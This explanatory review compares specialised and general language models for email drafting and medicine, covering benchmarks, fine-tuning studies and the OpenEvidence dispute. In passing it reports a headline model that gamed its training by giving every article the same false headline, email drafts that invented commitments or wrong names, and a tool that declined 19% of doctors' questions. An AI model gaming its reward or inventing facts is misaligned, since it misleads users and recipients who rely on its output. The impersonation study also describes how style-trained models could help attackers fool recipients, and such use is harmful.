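ART-E made 60% fewer errors than o3 and invented fewer answers than any model it was compared with. The final training run cost about $80 in computing time, roughly the price of 1,450 searches with o3. It also took a week's work by an experienced engineer.

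OpenPipe compared ART-E with o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from the first half of 2025, so the results don't show that a small trained model would beat today's best models. OpenPipe's current example also trains a newer model, a Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters. Gemini wrote the test questions from emails that contained the answers, so the test didn't cover questions the mailbox can't answer. Real users sometimes ask such questions, and the only right response is to tell them the answer isn't there.

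Corbitt recommends getting the best possible results from prompts before training anything. Prompting may be good enough, and it exposes faults in the search tools that would be harder to find during training.

### Whole messages or single sentences?

When software writes more of an email, the user types less but also has less say in its content. Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) studied this tradeoff in *Content-Driven Local Response* by having 126 people answer emails on their phones. The participants wrote some replies without AI. For others, they could tap a sentence in the incoming email and choose from suggested responses to it. For the rest, the software drafted the whole reply, with or without a prompt.

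Before writing each reply, participants read a short briefing, for example that they could not attend a reunion on a certain date. The language model's input did not include the briefing, just as an email program may have no record of what its user has decided.

| | No AI | Sentence suggestions | Whole-message drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per reply | 3.20 minutes | 2.95 minutes | 2.03 minutes |
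| Average keystrokes | 322 | 175 | 147 |
| Replies missing a key point | 13% | 23% | 18% |
| Participants' favourite | 4% | 44% | 49% |

Whole-message drafts saved more than a minute per reply, while the small saving from sentence suggestions could be due to chance. People sent 78% of the whole-message drafts without editing them.

The most serious problem came from replies the software drafted without any user input. Of 83 such replies, 49% missed a key point of the briefing. When people typed something first, whole-message drafts were about as reliable as replies written by hand. Typing a few words of prompt is therefore probably worth the effort for Gmail users, even when the tool can write a draft without them.

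Replies written with sentence suggestions missed key points most often. One likely reason is that people accepted 80% of these suggestions without typing anything to guide them, and rarely edited them. But this version also had a button that improved the whole reply, which people used for 76% of their emails, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sentence suggestions.

Participants felt less in control with either sentence suggestions or whole-message drafts than without AI help, and their ratings of control did not differ significantly between the two. But those who preferred sentence suggestions mentioned control in 29% of the comments explaining their choice, compared with 8% for those who preferred whole-message drafts. Zindulka and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Fu and colleagues, in which whole-message suggestions were faster but turned users into editors,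 while sentence suggestions left them with a greater sense of agency.

AI help also made people's emails more alike. On a measure of similarity in meaning, replies to the same email averaged 0.58 without AI, 0.73 with sentence suggestions and 0.76 with whole-message drafts. Personalisation might reduce this effect, but the model in the study had no information about its users.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, found that instructions such as "write in a warm, humorous style" often overrode what a model had learned about its user. As an alternative to such instructions, they multiplied the numbers that represent the user by an adjustable factor. A factor of 0 removes the personal style, and a factor above 1 exaggerates it. They tested headlines, paper titles and tweets rather than email, so it's unclear whether Gmail's "Formalize"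 and "Friendly" buttons have the same problem.

### Mistakes in the user's name

The recipient of an email may take a mistake in it as a promise and act on it. In one of Panza's examples, the instruction was to mention that the writer would be in the office on Thursday afternoon and Friday. The model trained on the mail of an Enron employee called Sara wrote, "I'll be out of the office on Friday." Two other models added that the writer would be in the office the following afternoon, which was not in the instruction. The model trained on Kay's mail signed another draft "Jeff".

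The original Llama 3 ended its drafts with "[Your Name]", which a user would notice at once. A mistake in Sara's draft is harder to notice because the draft is short, natural and in her style.

A fine-tuned model can also repeat names from its training text. When Liu, Diddee and Ippolito prompted their Wodehouse model to produce names, 50% of the names came from the books it had trained on. Leaving names out of the loss reduced this share to 23% with little effect on style. Training an email assistant the same way could teach it how Jo writes without teaching it to mention her former patients.

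Software can check some facts before the user sees a draft. In another project, Corbitt trained a model to write popular headlines, and it ended up giving every article the same false headline about mass layoffs at Google. He fixed this by adding a second language model that penalised any claim the article did not support. An email program could similarly check dates and prices against its sources. But it has no source for whether Jo wants to accept a deadline, so she still has to read the draft, and mistakes matter more when the email is a reply to a patient.

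### Convincing imitation

The same methods let someone else write in Jo's style. Nicolicioiu and colleagues showed people a mixture of 25 real and 25 generated emails from someone they knew, and asked which ones looked as if a bot had written them.

| Source of the email | Judged suspicious |
|---|---|
| The real person | 6 of 25 |
| Panza, trained on 80% of the person's emails | 7 of 25 |
| Panza, trained on 75 emails | 8 of 25 |
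| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | 16 of 25 |

The numbers are too small to show that Panza's emails are as convincing as real ones. One person suspected all five emails from the model with more training data. But the participants knew that some of the emails were fake, while most people reading their inbox are not looking for fakes.

An attacker who has exchanged enough emails with the victim already has the training data and would not need to break into their account. The attacker could also train a compressed version of Panza on a free cloud service. In a test on David's mailbox, that version kept his style, although its BLEU score fell from 26.5 to 20.7. Nicolicioiu and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures, which let a recipient check who sent an email without relying on how it sounds.

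## Does medical training improve a general model?

Medical training can improve a general model, but less often and by less than developers' own tests have suggested. When researchers compared ten medical models with the general models they came from, most of the medical models did no better and many did worse. MedGemma, a newer medical model from Google, beats its base model, but by a margin that varies a lot from test to test.

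Researchers have to compare each medical model with its own base model, because a lead over an older or smaller general model may come from a better starting model rather than the medical training.

### Exam questions and clinical notes

Most claims about medical models are based on multiple-choice exams. The best-known benchmark, MedQA, uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the best next step. One version offers four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%, and another offers five. MedQA has 1,273 test questions and about 10,000 more for training.

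Multiple-choice questions are convenient because a program can mark them. But each one includes the facts the model needs, and the right answer is always among the options. The best reply to the patient who forgot her tablet is to ask her a question, and a model can't earn credit for doing that on a multiple-choice exam.

Some benchmarks use clinical notes instead. Doctors and nurses write these for one another, with abbreviations, fragments and grammatical errors, so they differ greatly from exam questions or journal articles. A test question might be whether a note shows that the patient has diabetes, or what an abbreviation in it stands for.

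### What makes a comparison fair

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten medical language models with their base models, using two precautions that most developers had skipped.

The researchers chose the prompt separately for each model, because small changes in layout can alter a model's score. On one set of questions, the best prompt for a medical model called Clinical-Camel had the word "Question" between asterisks, followed by an equals sign. The best prompt for its base model, Llama 2, had the same instruction, but with three hash signs before the word and a colon after it. For each model, the researchers tried all 110 combinations of 11 layouts and 10 sets of worked examples. They kept the combination that scored best on a separate set of questions and used it for the real test.

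They also checked whether each difference could be due to chance. One of their tests, on medical genetics, has only 100 questions, so a lead of two percentage points is just two questions. They used a method called the bootstrap. They drew questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until the new set was as large as the original, then calculated the difference between the two models on that set. They did this 10,000 times and called the result a tie if the middle 95% of the differences spanned a range that included zero.

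With these precautions, the medical models beat their base models in 9.0% of comparisons on medical knowledge questions asked without worked examples. Without them, when the researchers tuned the prompt for the medical model only and counted any lead as a win, the same models won 74.2% of comparisons on the same questions. The ten models belong to seven families. According to Jeong and colleagues, the developers of four families had compared their model with its base model, but none had tested whether the difference could be due to chance.

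A fair comparison needs a base model with similar general training. Some medical models started from a version of Llama 2 without instruction tuning, so part of their lead over it comes from learning to answer questions at all. The test questions should also be no closer to the medical model's training data than its actual work will be.

### Models that gained nothing or got worse

Jeong and colleagues tested each pair of models with no worked examples, with three examples, and after fine-tuning both models on the benchmark's training questions.

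| Type of question | Setting | Medical model wins | Ties | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | After fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | No examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
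| Clinical notes | After fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The medical models had a clear advantage only on medical knowledge questions after fine-tuning, where they led by an average of 1.6 percentage points. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), covered seven of the models and only the knowledge questions, and its results were almost the same.

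The medical models had their highest loss rate on clinical notes, where they lost 17 of 30 comparisons with their base models (56.7%), tied 5 and won 8. In two of the three tests, the models had to say what an abbreviation meant. The researchers had to leave out the tests with longer notes because three examples would not have fitted into most of the models' prompts. The result is good evidence that these medical models were no better than their base models at reading short pieces of clinical text, but weaker evidence about whole patient records.

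The medical models lost some comparisons because they didn't answer in the required format. When the researchers forced every model to choose one of the option letters, losses on the knowledge questions fell from 34.8% to 14.6% when the prompt included no examples. BioMedGPT-LM-7B, for instance, had often refused to answer or written something irrelevant. That would still be a failure in a clinic, but it doesn't show that the model knew less medicine. Even with the forced choice, the medical models won only 16.9% of the comparisons.

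Other researchers found similar declines with different tests. In *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025) compared 12 medical models with their base models on six clinical tasks, and 11 of the 12 did worse. The researchers point out that earlier positive results came mainly from multiple-choice tests.

Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models*, used tests that were probably not in the medical models' training data, including difficult cases from medical journals and tasks such as summarising documents and assigning billing codes. The medical models did worse overall than the general models, especially on tasks that did not depend on medical knowledge, and were more likely to make things up. The study's preprint, *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem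 Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024), gives each model's scores. The table shows two of the tests. One uses 347 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and the other checks whether a model can detect that the answer is missing from a long patient record.

| Medical model | General model | NEJM cases: medical | NEJM cases: general | Missing answer: medical | Missing answer: general |
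|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B | 74.1% | 74.6% | 62.9% | 91.7% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 64.3% | 1.6% | 56.3% |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B | 37.2% | 46.4% | 7.8% | 42.5% |
| Med42-70B | Llama 2 70B | 56.5% | 43.5% | not tested | not tested |

The test of missing answers matters more for the clinic than the journal cases do, because a model that doesn't detect a gap in the patient's email may fill it with a guess. OpenBioLLM-70B matched the general model on the journal cases but was far worse at detecting gaps. JSL-MedMNX-7B, a medical model not in the table, was better at this than its general counterpart, so medical training doesn't inevitably weaken this ability.

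Some of these comparisons use a model other than the true base. Dorfner and colleagues compared BioMistral with version 0.2 of Mistral 7B, but Jeong and colleagues list version 0.1 as its base. Against version 0.1, BioMistral was the only medical model that did better on knowledge questions both with and without examples, and it lost none of those comparisons. So its medical training may well have helped, but not enough to match the newer version of the general model. The evidence that medical training helped OpenBioLLM-8B is weaker. Dorfner and colleagues compared it with the instruction-tuned Llama 3, which is harder to beat than its actual base, but in Jeong and colleagues' tests it also lost to the base more often than it won.

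*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, September 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. In one task, the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. Llama scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In the other, they judged whether a word in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. Llama scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, where guessing would score 50%.

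Of the 368 words that UltraMedical got wrong and Llama got right, 367 were ordinary words, such as "tablet", that UltraMedical classed as jargon. It was also more overconfident than Llama. The researchers traced much of the bias to a few parts of the network that pushed it towards the answer "jargon". Llama has the same parts but relies on them less. Reducing their influence raised UltraMedical's score to 56.1%, so the fine-tuning seems to have changed how much the model relies on parts it already had. Keng and Sun studied only one pair of models, so they could not separate the effect of medical data in general from the effect of UltraMedical's particular training.

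### Models that improved

Google made MedGemma from its open Gemma 3 models, in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. Its text training relied mainly on distillation from a larger model. The larger model answered questions from several medical exams and health-question collections, plus about 200,000 questions it had written in the same style. Google then applied reinforcement learning. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives these scores.

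| Benchmark | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.7% | 64.4% | 74.9% | 87.7% |
| MedXpertQA (text questions) | 11.6% | 14.2% | 15.7% | 25.7% |

The larger MedGemma used extra computation while answering to reach 87.7%, and Google does not list any for Gemma. Google's later *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the same model a score of 85.3%, still about ten points above Gemma's.

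Two independent studies from 2026 confirm that MedGemma improves on Gemma. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. It ranks models by average win rate, which measures how a model does against the others, not the percentage of answers it gets right. On the 19 benchmarks that a program can mark, medical training raised the 27-billion-parameter model's win rate from 0.461 to 0.502 and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 0.321 to 0.378. The gains appeared on most of the benchmarks.

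Warner and colleagues dealt with the format problem by accepting either the letter of an answer or its text, rather than tuning the prompt for each model as Jeong and colleagues had. They had noticed that medical models were especially prone to ignoring format instructions while still choosing the right answer, so stricter marking would have hidden some of the gain.

The results for the study's other medical models are harder to interpret. Baichuan-M2, from the Chinese company Baichuan, scored 0.552, while its base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, scored 0.500. However, Baichuan-M2 reasons at length before it answers and Qwen2.5 does not, so the improvement may come from learning to reason. The larger Baichuan-M3 started from a model that already reasoned, and it scored 0.598 on the same benchmarks, slightly below its base model's 0.603. On open-ended tasks, which other language models graded,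 Baichuan-M3 scored 0.568 and its base model scored 0.516. For a third model, AntAngelMed, the paper reports a rise from 0.517 to 0.552 in the text but from 0.487 to 0.489 in a table, so the gain could be moderate or close to zero.

Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, ran a smaller and more tightly controlled test. Buskila gave all 1,273 MedQA test questions three times each to compressed versions of Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B that can run on an ordinary computer.

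| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Medical training raised the score by 6.8 points, far more than chance would explain. MedGemma correctly answered 231 questions that Gemma got wrong, but it also missed 144 that Gemma got right. A clinic that switched to MedGemma would have to look for new mistakes like these, which the average doesn't show. The gain was about half the 13.7 points that Google reported on the same benchmark, perhaps because of the compression or the different prompts.

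The changes with retrieval were small enough to be due to chance. For each question, the search program added up to three passages from explanations written for a different medical exam. Exam questions usually require the model to combine several findings about a patient, so a passage about one of them may not help much. Buskila also suggests that a model this small may struggle to use the extra passages while solving the question, and that MedGemma may already have learned much of what they contained.

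Continued pre-training can help too, at least in a language other than English. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) collected 7.3 million German medical documents from the web and trained three general models on them. The table gives each model's average score on four German tests of medical knowledge.

| Base model | Before | After continued pre-training | After merging |
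|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

Merging blends the parameters of the newly trained model with those of its base model. The researchers did this because training on raw text had damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. It did not fully work, as the merged Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12 for the base model. When another language model compared whole answers, the merged Qwen model beat its base 66% of the time. The merged 24-billion-parameter model lost to its base despite its higher exam score.

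### When the model has the sources

Medical training is less useful when the prompt already contains the facts. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested this with 81 meta-analyses, which are papers that combine the results of many earlier studies. The models wrote each paper's conclusion, either from the title alone or with summaries of the earlier studies in the prompt. Three language models scored the conclusions from 0 to 5.

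| Material in the prompt | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Five summaries for each search | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Ten summaries for each search | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |
| Every relevant summary and no others | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |

MedGemma's lead fell to 0.14 when the prompt included every relevant summary, less than the uncertainty in either score. Ha and colleagues conclude that providing sources largely cancels the benefit of medical training. The last two rows support this conclusion, but MedGemma kept most of its lead with five summaries for each search. Supplying all the summaries raised Gemma's score by 0.81, about twice as much as medical training did.

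Retrieval helped here but not in Buskila's test, probably because the summaries contained the evidence for the conclusion, while passages about a different exam seldom contain the answer to a question. The clinic's task is closer to the one in *MedMeta*, because the right leaflet contains the missed-dose rule.

Medical training did not make MedGemma reject false claims in its source material. When Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in the summaries, MedGemma scored 1.00 and Gemma 0.98. Every model they tested used the reversed claims to write a coherent but false conclusion.

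### Why the studies disagree

One possible reason is the age of the base model. Newer general models were trained on more medical text, so further medical training should add less. Nearly all the medical models that Jeong and colleagues tested were trained mainly on articles from PubMed, a public database of medical research that common pre-training collections already include. Some results fit this explanation. Med42, built on Llama 2, scored 13 points higher than the general model on the NEJM cases, while OpenBioLLM-70B, built on the newer Llama 3, showed no gain. But age can't be the main reason, because Gemma 3 is newer than either and still benefited. In the German study, the stronger Qwen2.5 7B gained almost as much as Mistral 7B.

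The training method explains more. Several of the models that did worst, such as Meditron-7B and BioMedGPT-LM-7B, had continued pre-training on journal articles and guidelines. MedGemma learned from a stronger model's answers, which could supply knowledge and reasoning that Gemma lacked. Dorfner and colleagues noticed that models with only supervised fine-tuning declined less than those with continued pre-training. OpenBioLLM-8B, which they put in the fine-tuned group, is an exception, as it scored less than half as much as Llama 3 on the NEJM cases. The German results show that training on raw text can also work, perhaps because the base models had seen less medical German than medical English.

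The direct test would be to give one base model two kinds of medical training, but none of these studies did this. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled version of their own, but the results were too unreliable to use.

Training on questions from the same exam as the test inflates some gains. Google trained MedGemma on 9,275 of MedQA's training questions, which are separate from its test questions, and on none from MedXpertQA. The smaller MedGemma gained 13.7 points on MedQA and only 2.6 on MedXpertQA, as one would expect if it had mostly learned to take a particular exam, although MedXpertQA is also much harder, which may have limited the gain. The larger model gained 10 points on MedXpertQA, so training on MedQA questions can't account for its whole improvement. The overlap still affects how to interpret Buskila's result, because MedGemma had trained on questions from the exam used in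 that test and Gemma may not have, as far as anyone outside Google knows.

The benefit of medical training also depends on the task. After fine-tuning, the medical models in Jeong and colleagues' study won more than half the comparisons on medical knowledge and almost none on clinical notes. Similarly, OpenBioLLM-70B matched Llama 3 on the journal cases but scored 7.4 out of 100, against Llama 3's 19.7, at assigning the exact diagnosis codes for a hospital stay. Working with notes and assigning codes depend on careful reading and following instructions, which medical training doesn't necessarily improve and can damage. Without fine-tuning, however, the medical models won more often on notes than on knowledge questions, partly because two of them had base models without instruction tuning.

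Model size has no consistent effect on whether medical training helps. The small medical models fell furthest behind in Dorfner and colleagues' tests but gained the most in the German study. MedGemma's smaller version gained slightly more than the larger one in *Medmarks* and much less on MedXpertQA. Small models seem to gain more from a good training method and lose more from a bad one. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that the same amount of training changes a large model's weights less, but they did not measure this.

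The training method and the choice of test explain most of the disagreement. Medical training helps most when it gives the model something new, such as a better model's answers or text in a language it had less of in its earlier training, and when the test requires medical knowledge that isn't in the prompt. A clinic that supplies the patient's record and the leaflet in the prompt can expect a smaller benefit than the MedQA scores suggest.

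### Newer general models catch up

A medical model can beat its base model and still be the wrong choice, because general models improve quickly. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, Google's updated 4-billion-parameter medical model scores 69.1% on the MedQA exam benchmark. Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of the same size, scores 76.8%, and Google's own general model Gemini 3 Pro scores 95.1%. On MedMCQA, another exam benchmark, the medical model scores 59.8% and Qwen3 VL 4B scores 63.7%.

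The same happened to Baichuan-M2. It beat Qwen2.5, but the newer and slightly smaller Qwen3 30B narrowly passed it on benchmarks that a program can score, 0.559 to 0.552. Baichuan-M2 stayed ahead on open-ended tasks, 0.476 to 0.413. In *MedMeta*, the general Qwen3 8B, with less than a third of the parameters of MedGemma 27B, matched it when both had all the relevant summaries.

The models in these comparisons differ in much more than medical training, so the results can't show whether that training works. They still give an idea of how long its advantage may last. A clinic that picked MedGemma for its exam scores in 2025 could now get better scores from a general model of the same size. Google could perhaps regain the lead by repeating MedGemma's training on a newer Gemma.

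## When does a specialised system still beat the best general models?

The best evidence for specialised systems comes from predicting outcomes that general training text doesn't contain, such as which of a hospital's patients will be readmitted. These systems need many past cases to train on. Studies disagree about whether specialised systems are also better at answering ordinary medical questions. In 2023, a general model with good prompts overtook the best medical model, and in 2026 two studies reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, a question-answering tool that many American doctors use.

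For a hospital choosing a system, the relevant comparison is between the specialised system and the strongest general model available, whatever its size, rather than the specialised system's own base model.

### Med-PaLM 2 and Medprompt

Google's Med-PaLM was the first model to reach a passing score on the MedQA exam benchmark, with 67.2%. Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, scored up to 86.5%, according to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023). Google had changed three things at once: it used a newer base model, PaLM 2, fine-tuned it on medical questions, and prompted it more elaborately.

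The fine-tuning data included 193,000 exam questions and only 64 questions with long written answers. Google repeated those 64 so often that they made up a quarter of the training mixture. For each exam question, the model first wrote 11 explanations with answers. The program then added these to the prompt, had the model write a refined answer 33 times, and chose the most common one, so each question took 44 runs of the model.

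Even then, the lead over OpenAI's general model GPT-4 was only about five questions out of 1,273. Singhal and colleagues report that GPT-4 had scored 86.1% before any fine-tuning.

Six months later, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, got GPT-4 past 90% without changing its parameters. Most of them worked at Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Their prompting method, Medprompt, finds the training questions most similar to each test question and puts them in the prompt as worked examples. GPT-4 wrote the step-by-step explanations for these examples in advance, whereas Google had used clinicians. Medprompt then runs the test question several times and takes the most common answer. It reorders the answer options each time because an option's position in the list may affect whether a model chooses it.

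*From Medprompt to o1* (2024) gives GPT-4's exact score with Medprompt as 90.2%. That is 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2 made, or about 47 more correct answers. Medprompt also used far fewer runs per question and beat the previous best on all nine medical datasets that Nori and colleagues tried. They kept 20% of each dataset unseen until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on that part, so they had not simply fitted the prompts to the test. This check can't show whether the questions were in GPT-4's pre-training data.

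Medprompt shows that a strong general model can make up for a lack of medical tuning on multiple-choice exams, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning is unnecessary, as people often cite it to do. Like Google's fine-tuning, Medprompt depends on a large set of medical exam questions with answers. Google used such questions to change its model's parameters, while Microsoft put them in the prompt. GPT-4 was also a different and probably stronger base model than PaLM 2, and nobody published a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on Google's data.

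Google also wanted Med-PaLM 2 to give safer written answers, which the Medprompt study did not test. On 240 questions meant to provoke harmful or biased answers, raters judged 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to carry a low risk of harm, compared with 79.4% of Med-PaLM's.

In 2024, *From Medprompt to o1* described medical pre-training as crucial when models were small but unnecessary for newer general models. Hospitals, however, usually buy a product that combines a model with a search system, a medical library and a layout designed for doctors. These products became the subject of a much angrier argument.

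### The dispute over OpenEvidence and UpToDate

OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions and cites medical literature. The company says an estimated 40% of US physicians use it. UpToDate Expert AI is a similar tool from the publisher of a well-known medical reference work. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared both tools with three general models in a paper published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026.

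The first two tests used 500 questions from MedQA and 500 tasks from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. The third used 100 questions that doctors at NYU Langone had asked the hospital's own GPT service. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each one. Three physicians scored each answer. The scores below come from Dennstädt's article *Medicine*, for the German technology site Heise.

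| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google's AI search summaries | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models outscored both medical tools on every test, though Claude answered only three more MedQA questions correctly than OpenEvidence. On the doctors' questions, the medical tools scored about the same as the summaries Google shows above its search results. The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems.

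UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models, which could explain much of its low score. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's other answers averaged about 3.7, slightly above Gemini's overall score. A doctor might reasonably prefer a tool that sometimes declines to answer over one that almost always answers.

Both companies criticised the study, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (Spichak, 2026). OpenEvidence objected that the general models had probably trained on the public benchmarks' questions and answers. The study's peer reviewers had already raised this problem, and the researchers had added the doctors' questions in response. UpToDate called that sample small and impossible to reproduce. The researchers had released their scoring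 guide and some example questions, but not the full set.

OpenEvidence also alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and demanded a retraction and an apology. It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to run a competing product inside NYU, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann replied that he and his colleagues stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the journal and the hospital required. They submitted the study on 1 December 2025, so it can't have been a reaction to a refusal in 2026, but that doesn't settle whether they should have disclosed the request.

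Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Adam Rodman of the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, who were not involved in the study, told Spichak that its most convincing part was the doctors' questions. Ghassemi added that general models write more fluently, which would help them with human raters.

A preprint from later in June found the opposite. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search switched on. For questions from their own specialty, 149 physicians saw two unlabelled answers at a time and said which was better. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each system won on accuracy minus the percentage it lost. Ties count as neither wins nor losses.

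| System | OpenEvidence's questions | HealthBench questions | When its answer was longer | When its answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +14.1 | +35.9 | +17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −9.1 | +7.1 | −20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −2.9 | +6.1 | −25.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −8.0 | +2.1 | −23.2 |

OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking. GPT-5.5 probably did poorly in large part because its answers were short. It wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and all four systems did better when they wrote more, though OpenEvidence won even with shorter answers.

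OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation. None of the preprint's authors works for the company, and Feng analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers on accuracy, by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 among account holders. The raters often disagreed, though. Their agreement beyond chance was between 23% and 38% on four of the five qualities and only 9% on ease of checking.

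The most notable of the many differences between the two studies, which include model versions and scoring methods, is the choice of questions. General models won in the NYU study, where the questions came from doctors who had chosen to ask a GPT model, while OpenEvidence won in the preprint, where the doctors had chosen OpenEvidence. Doctors probably take different questions to different tools. Rodman told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. OpenEvidence's smaller lead on the HealthBench questions fits this explanation, but the explanation doesn't show why OpenEvidence was so far behind on the same benchmark in the NYU study. One difference is that the NYU researchers used a panel of three AI models as judges. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models usually agreed with the physicians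 about the best system but not about the order of the rest, and GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers.

Neither result shows much about the effect of fine-tuning. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the companies have not published their tools' base models, design or training. OpenEvidence's strengths could come from fine-tuning, better literature search, or instructions about how doctors like their answers. An older comparison points to search. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), OpenEvidence gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 24% of questions, while general models without access to the literature managed 2% to 10%. A third system, ChatRWD, reached 58% by running new comparative studies on demand. General models have since gained web search, so access to sources no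 longer distinguishes OpenEvidence from them.

MedQA also can't settle whether specialised systems beat the best general models, because top systems now score too close to 100% for the exam to separate them. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's new Darwin model answered every question correctly, as Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. Gemini had already scored 97.4%.

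### Lang1: predicting what happens to patients

Oermann's group has also produced some of the best evidence for specialising. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Oermann and Chen, 2025) describes Lang1, a family of small models that NYU pre-trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens of its own patient records and 627 billion tokens of web text. The records cover about 11.7 million patients over twenty years.

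Lang1's job is to predict five things from a doctor's note:

- whether the patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge
- whether the patient will die in hospital
- how long the stay will last
- how heavy the patient's burden of chronic illness is
- whether the insurer will refuse to pay

The researchers turned each prediction into a multiple-choice question and fine-tuned Lang1 on notes from past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knew. They had up to 362,259 of these notes for predicting readmission.

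They scored the models with a measure called AUROC. For a yes-or-no outcome such as readmission, AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who came back than to one who did not. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. The figures below come from a revised version by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) and cover patients treated in 2024, after the training data ends.

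| Model | Parameters | Trained on the task? | Average AUROC | Range over the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | yes | 85.2% | 76.7–95.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | yes, with LoRA | 80.5% | 70.4–91.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | no | 72.5% | 60.4–94.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | yes | 72.4% | 64.4–78.8% |
| GPT-4o | not public | no | 59.5% | 49.4–69.8% |

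Lang1 beat every rival on every task. Its lead over the best untrained model was largest for insurance refusals, at 23.66 percentage points, and smallest for deaths, at 1.66.

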